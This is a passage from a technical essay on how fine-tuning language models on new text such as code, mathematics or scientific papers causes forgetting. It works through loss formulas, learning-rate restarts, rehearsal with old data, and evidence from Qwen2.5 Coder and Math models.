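Here L₀ is the loss before fine-tuning, D is the number of new tokens available, and N is now the number of weights. The other constants differ by source. For scientific papers, A = 1,523, B = 544, α = 0.74, β = 0.30 and E = 0.06.

With 30 million new tokens, A·D^β is about 267,000. For the smallest model, N^α is about 430,000, so the loss on pretraining text rises by 0.62 + 0.06 = 0.68 nats per token. If 1% of the training text is old, 1 + Bp is 6.44, and the model forgets as if it had 6.44 times as many weights. This reduces the first term from 0.62 to 0.16 and the total increase in loss from 0.68 to 0.22. The table repeats this calculation for other sources and for the largest model.

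| New text, 30 million tokens | 41 million weights | With 1% old text | 1.27 billion weights | With 1% old text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Code | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Scientific papers | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Mathematics exercises | 1.82 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The small model forgets most when the new text is least like web pages, and adding old text also helps most in that case. For scientific papers, adding 1% of old text reduces the first term by a factor of four, the same reduction as training on a hundredth of the new data.

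The formula's reported error of about 0.5% is a share of the whole loss, so the formula is less precise about forgetting than that figure suggests. If the loss is around 3, the error is about 0.015, or about a fifth of a 0.07 rise in loss. The runs also stopped at 30 million new tokens, while developers of specialist models use more than 100,000 times as many.

### Restarting at a high learning rate

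The constant E is the part of the rise that remains even with very little new data or a very large model. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate. Developers lower the rate towards the end of pretraining so that the weights can settle, and here the final rate was a hundredth of the peak. Fine-tuning then used a constant rate of a thirtieth of the peak, about three times the final pretraining rate. Training at that rate undoes some of the settling, and would do so even if all the text were old.

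For the largest model trained on scientific papers, E makes up more than half of the 0.11 rise. If the explanation is right, much of this model's measured forgetting is unrelated to what it learned from the new text. Lowering the learning rate again would probably reverse most of that part, so it should not count as overwriting. Much higher rates are riskier. When Bethune and colleagues varied the rate for their largest model, rates that were too high raised the loss on pretraining text, while very low rates made the new learning too slow.

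### Why a little old text protects so much

Rehearsal, which means training on some of the old data alongside the new, can preserve old knowledge with very little old data. In one of the runs with 1% old text, the model had trained on only about 600,000 old tokens by its best point, or about 0.01% of even the smallest model's pretraining data. That is too little text to reteach most of what a model knows, so it must be protecting knowledge that it doesn't contain.

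The curvature of the old loss suggests how. With a share p of old text, training minimises

(1 − p) × new loss + p × old loss

In the earlier toy model, the old loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0.01 in the others. Suppose training on the new text applies a constant gradient of 0.01 along every direction, for long enough to move the weights a distance of 1 along each. Without rehearsal, this raises the old loss by 50 along the steep direction and by 0.005 along each flat one.

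With 1% old text, the old loss pulls the weights back along the steep direction with a strength of 0.01 × 100 × a, where a is the distance moved. This pull balances the push from the new text at a = 0.0099, where the damage is only 0.005. Along a flat direction the pull is 10,000 times weaker, and the weights still move 0.985. Rehearsal therefore lets the weights move far overall and mainly limits movement in the directions where it would do the most harm.

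Rehearsal works less well when the old text is very limited. Bethune and colleagues limited the old text for their smallest model to between 32,000 and 3.2 million tokens. A small supply was enough when there was little new data, but with a lot of new data, training lasted longer and repeated the same old passages many times. The model therefore began to memorise them, and its loss on other pretraining text rose.

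Facts that were rare in pretraining are probably the easiest to overwrite. A rehearsal sample of 0.01% of the pretraining text would include about ten mentions of a fact that appeared 100,000 times, but would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including a fact that appeared ten times. Rare facts also add little to the average old loss, so they hardly affect the pull towards the old weights. They may survive if they rely on features that the common text protects. Otherwise, rehearsal would probably do little to preserve them.

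### Specialist models that moved as far as their own size

Models retrained on huge amounts of code or mathematics are the hardest case for the idea that old knowledge survives because updates are small. Altaf compared three of them with the general Qwen2.5 models they came from and found a relative displacement of 89% for Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, 92% for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and 156% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Two unrelated matrices of equal norm would typically be 141% apart, so the mathematics model's weights must have increased in norm as well as changed direction.

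These updates aren't low-rank either. Their stable ranks are 19% to 20% of the maximum, compared with 5% for the ordinary instruct version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. A random update of only 12.7% was enough to ruin a small Qwen3 model's arithmetic, so small weight changes don't explain whatever knowledge these specialist models kept.

The Coder models kept a good deal of their old knowledge. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives scores of 42.0% for Coder-0.5B and 53.6% for Coder-1.5B on MMLU's school and university questions, where guessing gets 25%. The general models' scores in *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) show how much the larger Coder models lost.

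| Test | 14B general | 14B Coder | 32B general | 32B Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 79.7 | 75.2 | 83.3 | 79.1 |
| HellaSwag | 84.3 | 80.2 | 85.2 | 83.0 |
| WinoGrande | 81.0 | 76.8 | 82.0 | 80.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 67.3 | 66.0 | 70.4 | 70.5 |

The average loss was 3.5 points at 14 billion weights and 1.9 at 32 billion. At 7 billion, the MMLU score fell from 74.2% to 68.0%. Altaf measured how far the weights moved only in the smaller models, but the larger ones trained on the same number of tokens, so their weights probably moved a long way too.

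The training data may explain this. The main stage used 5.2 trillion tokens, of which 70% were code, 20% general text and 10% mathematics. The general text came from Qwen2.5's pretraining data, so the training included about a trillion tokens of rehearsal. Hui and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-weight model on three mixtures to choose the best one.

| Code / text / mathematics | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K | BigCodeBench (coding) |
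|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 42.8 | 58.3 | 23.8 | 40.3 |
| 85 / 10 / 5 | 56.8 | 70.0 | 52.5 | 36.2 |
| 70 / 20 / 10 | 62.9 | 73.5 | 64.5 | 38.3 |

Training on code alone left MMLU 31 points below the general model's 74.2%. Using a mixture with 20% general text and 10% mathematics recovered 20 of those points but lowered the coding test score by 2 points. This is the clearest evidence that rehearsal, and not the size of the update, protected these models, but Hui and colleagues don't report how far each mixture moved the weights. Even the model trained only on code scored well above chance on MMLU. It may have kept some of its old knowledge, or it may have learned from the ordinary English in code comments and documentation.

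The results for the mathematics models are harder to interpret. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, say they trained on more than a trillion tokens but not how much of that text was general. The scores closest to a general test are for MMLU's science and mathematics subjects. Math-1.5B scores 51.3% on these, and the 72-billion-weight version scores 82.8%, almost the same as the general model's 82.7%. Training on mathematics could easily teach much of what those subjects test, so the scores don't show whether the models still know any history or law.

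The 156% displacement may also be too high. The previous generation of Qwen mathematics models started from unfinished checkpoints of the general models, not from the released versions. If the Qwen2.5 mathematics models did the same, Altaf's figure includes the distance between the unfinished checkpoint and the released one.

### Preserving old knowledge or teaching it again

The Coder models rehearsed with a trillion tokens of general text, so they may have lost some of their old knowledge and learned it again during the same run. A new model could learn a great deal from that much text. It amounts to nearly 700 tokens for every weight in Coder-1.5B, while Bethune and colleagues pretrained their models from scratch on about 100 per weight. Rehearsal with 600,000 tokens doesn't raise this problem.

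The finished 7-billion-weight Coder scored 68.0% on MMLU, 5 points more than the model trained on the same data proportions in the mixture experiment. The experiment was presumably much shorter, so the Coder's score may have dropped early and then recovered as training on general text continued. Later changes to the data and an extra stage of training on long files could also explain the difference.

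The other case is Ling-Coder-Lite, a code model whose training text was at least 20% natural language. *Every Sample Matters* (2025) reports that the model's average on four general benchmarks rose by 12 points during training on code, and attributes the gain to the natural-language text. Retaining old knowledge can't by itself raise a score by 12 points, so the model must have learned something from that text, either new knowledge or better use of the old. With this much rehearsal data, a good final score is weak evidence that any particular piece of old knowledge survived.

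### How much room does a model have?

A model with limited storage may have to lose old knowledge to make room for new. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated in 2024 that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, or about 1 bit when each fact appears 100 times in training instead of 1,000. In 2025, Morris and colleagues estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter, based on memorisation of random data. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, the smallest model in Bethune and colleagues' experiments could hold 80 to 150 million bits, and the largest 2.5 to 4.6 billion.

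The formula for the loss on new text gives a rough estimate of how much capacity it would take to memorise the training data. After training on 30 million tokens of scientific papers, the smallest model's loss on unseen papers is about 2.2 nats, or 3.1 bits, per token. Memorising all the training papers word for word would therefore take around 94 million bits, which is most or all of what the model can hold. The largest model predicts the papers better and would need about 77 million bits, only 2% to 3% of its capacity. These figures are for full memorisation, which neither model reached, because the measurements come from the point before memorising began to hurt.

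Bethune and colleagues hypothesize that small models forget more because they have less capacity. This could be true even if the large model has no empty space. Both models were trained on far more than they could store, so both may have been nearly full after pretraining. If so, the new papers would displace a larger share of the small model's knowledge than of the large one's. *Lemur* (2023), which describes a code and language model built on Llama, similarly says that ten parts code to one part text worked well for Llama, but that smaller models have less capacity for both and may need a different balance.

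A model with spare capacity can keep its old knowledge, but nothing steers training towards the unused weights. This is why the 7-billion-weight Qwen model could lose so much from training on code alone, whether or not it had spare capacity. It is also why Bethune and colleagues could prevent most forgetting in the smallest model by adding a little old text to the training data, without adding any weights.

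### What would relearning cost?

These measurements can't distinguish overwriting from suppression, because they all test the model as it is at the end of training. Even the small models that lost up to 80% of their pretraining progress could still recover within a few hundred training steps, if their old features were intact and only the output had shifted towards the new text.

The savings method would directly test whether training overwrote the old knowledge. Developers could take the 7-billion-weight model trained only on code and count how many tokens of general text it takes to raise its MMLU score from 42.8% back to 74.2%. A few billion would suggest that most of the knowledge had survived, while nearly as many as the original pretraining used would mean that training had overwritten it. The control would be a model of the same size trained from scratch on the same code.

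Hui et al. and Yang et al. report final scores but not how much training the specialist models would need to relearn old knowledge, so their results don't show how much of it the models lost. In the earlier experiment with invented biographies, recoverable knowledge declined slowly, but that experiment can't show how far it would decline over trillions of tokens.

Invented facts could also show whether rehearsal preserves knowledge or teaches it again. Developers could add made-up biographies to the pretraining data, leave them out of the rehearsal text, and test the model on them after the long run on code. If the model still knew some of the biographies, or relearned them from far fewer examples than a control needed, that knowledge would have survived a weight change as large as the weights themselves.
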